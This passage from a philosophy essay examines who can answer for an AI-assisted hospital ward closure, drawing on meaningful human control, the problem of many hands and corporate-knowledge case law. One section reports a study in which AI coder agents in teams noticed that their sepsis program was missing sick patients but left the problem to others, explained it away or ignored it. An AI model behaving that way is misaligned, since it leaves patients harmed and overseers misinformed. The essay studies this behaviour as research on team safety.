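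The system at Westbrook only gives advice, but having a person involved does not ensure that a person is in control. A director who signs whatever the system recommends is doing little more than "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote.

The reviewer who confirmed the 41 minutes doesn't meet requirement (a). The reviewer learns almost nothing about how good the system's advice is, or what the closure would do, by checking one correct answer against the ambulance logs. The reviewer may expect complaints if the figure is wrong, but probably doesn't expect any if the closure turns out to be a mistake.

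Suppose a deputy approved all forty steps and the director read only the one-page summary. The deputy knows far more than the reviewer about the likely effects of the closure. But the deputy can't tell from forty correct answers which questions the system tends to leave out, and so meets requirement (a) only in part. The deputy may also fail requirement (b), because the director signs. The director knows that residents will hold them responsible, but knows little about the system. Together, the deputy and the director resemble the programmers and the commanders.

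Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more for the tracing condition than access to the whole tree. The director could reply that access put them "in a position to understand" it, but then a director who never opened the tree could also meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders currently meet either requirement, because a commander would have to weigh a weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war and its resistance to tampering, among other things, and official procedures alone don't give anyone the ability to do this. They want the people who use such systems to be trained, and they think designers have a duty to make the systems reasonably easy for users to check.

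Even a director who fully met the tracing condition might not be able to answer the woman. They might know that the system is reliable about travel times and poor at generating alternatives, and they might accept responsibility for using it. They could still not know whether this advice followed the staffing rule or the savings rule. The tracing condition concerns the system's abilities and effects in general, but she is asking about one decision.

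### Forty people who each owe an answer

Sharing the job of answering among everyone who took part runs into what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in 1980, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. At Westbrook, each reviewer can truthfully say that their own step was right. Some may even oppose the closure, since a group can approve every step by majority and still reach a result that all its members would reject.

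Kiener thinks AI creates the opposite problem, in which too many people are responsible. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

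Kiener argues that Carol and Dan each owe an answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people are involved. He says that a person either owes an answer or doesn't, though the size of their contribution may affect how strong the duty is and whom the victims should ask first.

If something goes wrong on the road to Eastgate, Kiener's view may require many of the reviewers to answer for it. The woman could ask all forty and learn that each had checked the evidence carefully. Each answer could be honest and adequate for that reviewer's part, but she still wouldn't know why the ward closed. Even if Kiener has shown that many people owe her an answer, the authority still has to make sure that one of them can explain the closure.

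### When a court adds up what employees know

Organisations can also break the law when each employee knows only part of what is going on. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a rule that required American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, after a grand jury subpoenaed it.

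The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would punish it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the instruction and the conviction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and shouldn't be able to claim innocence on the ground that nobody had combined it.

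At Westbrook, one reviewer knew about the ambulance station beside the ward, and another knew about the plan to sell the site. If a court followed the trial judge's approach, it could treat the authority as knowing both facts, even though no employee had connected them. The court would not have to decide whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

The case is a weaker precedent than the instruction suggests. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the rule wilfully, either because an employee deliberately failed to file a report or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duty. There was also evidence that individual employees knew enough by themselves. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". (The jury acquitted that head teller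 of the charges against her personally.)

Later courts have been more doubtful. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar instruction in a case about a company that advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. The company had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it also worked with businesses that had a stake in such recycling. The instruction allowed the jury to find that the company had knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the promise and the other work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court thought this could turn an honest mistake into fraud, and set aside the fraud verdict.

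It also explained why the False Claims Act, the law in that case, didn't need the theory. Under the Act, a company is already liable if it acts with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, which could include organising itself so that it never learns certain facts. Under that approach, a court judging Westbrook would ask whether the authority had been reckless to divide the case among forty people without giving anyone the job of looking for connections. American courts still haven't settled how to establish what a company knew or intended. *Speech Without Speakers* (Ligansky, 2024) describes continuing differences among federal appeals courts in securities fraud cases.

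Adding employees' knowledge together may be a good way to decide who pays, and it gives organisations a reason to make their staff talk to one another. But it doesn't help the woman at the meeting, who needed somebody to connect the two facts about the ambulance station before the ward closed, even if a court can attribute both to the authority years later.

### What a safety lead changed in teams of AI agents

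Organisations often try to solve the problem of many hands by naming one responsible person. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. The teams divided their work much as the reviewers do, so the results are useful here, though they don't show how people would behave.

In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which they were told is fatal if missed. They had records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The targets were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500.

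No program could meet both targets. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how to weigh missed cases against money, a decision rather like the one about Westbrook.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. A project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a workspace but couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

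To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. On average, an agent noticed in 27% of the ordinary team runs. When agents did notice, they were more likely than a single agent to leave the problem to someone else, explain it away or ignore it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

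The researchers then tried various ways of organising the team. In one, the project manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and free to change any part of it. In another, the project manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The researchers tried the same changes on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles, where the targets were many views and little misinformation. The table gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

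| Arrangement | Sepsis (percentage points) | News (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, having a safety lead brought the average team up to the level of a single agent. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems. This suggests that forty reviewers who each feel responsible for the closure may not replace one person whose job is to examine all of it.

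On the news task, however, a lead made almost no difference without the document, and even teams with both didn't match the single agent. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours and didn't control them, so even the larger figure doesn't prove that they caused the difference. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams using one older model above those of a single agent.

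The safety lead could test the whole program and rewrite another coder's work, which a person who merely signs a decision may be unable to do. To give the director a similar role, the authority would have to provide time to test the whole case against particular journeys, such as the woman's, and the power to reopen any of the forty steps. Srinivasan and colleagues measured what the teams built, so their results don't show whether a safety lead could have explained the decision.

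### Taking the decision on trust

This may seem to ask too much of a director. Ministers and company directors sign decisions every day that rest on work they couldn't do or check, and we still expect them to answer for them. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in 1985. He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if they couldn't follow those reasons. He also argued that people who refused to depend on others would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

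Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar dependence in aviation. In an emergency, an airliner's collision avoidance system may steer the plane before the pilot has time to think. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will allow them to fly safely, or to have others check it. This requires trusting engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did a job badly and the pilot couldn't have known, that person may be responsible for an accident.

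This seems right about much of the Westbrook case. The director can tell the woman how the 41-minute figure was checked and by whom, and if she doubts it, somebody can check it again.

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks moral questions are different. She accepts that people can come to know from someone trustworthy that an action is right or wrong. But unless they also understand why, they can't justify the action to others. Suppose the director tells the woman that an expert judged £4 million a year to be worth the extra risk. She learns who made the judgement but still has no reason she could accept or dispute.

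The director can take most of the 36 leaf answers on trust, but not the last join, where somebody has to decide how much risk the saving is worth. Some lower steps need the same care, because judging whether something is "safe enough" or "in time" also means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Someone could object that public officials often apply values they didn't choose. If elected councillors had debated the savings rule and voted for it, the director could properly follow it without agreeing with it, and the woman could take her objection to the councillors. This is a good reply to Hills about the director, but it means the councillors need the understanding instead. The reply fails if they approved the same one-page summary because they trusted the director.

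A director who can't give the reasons for the closure can still answer for having trusted the procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to accept responsibility for the outcome. A director who relied on forty careful reviewers and a system with a long record of good advice has a far better defence than someone who tossed a coin. But giving that defence is still less than answering for the decision itself, because the director could have given the same defence if the system had advised keeping Westbrook open.
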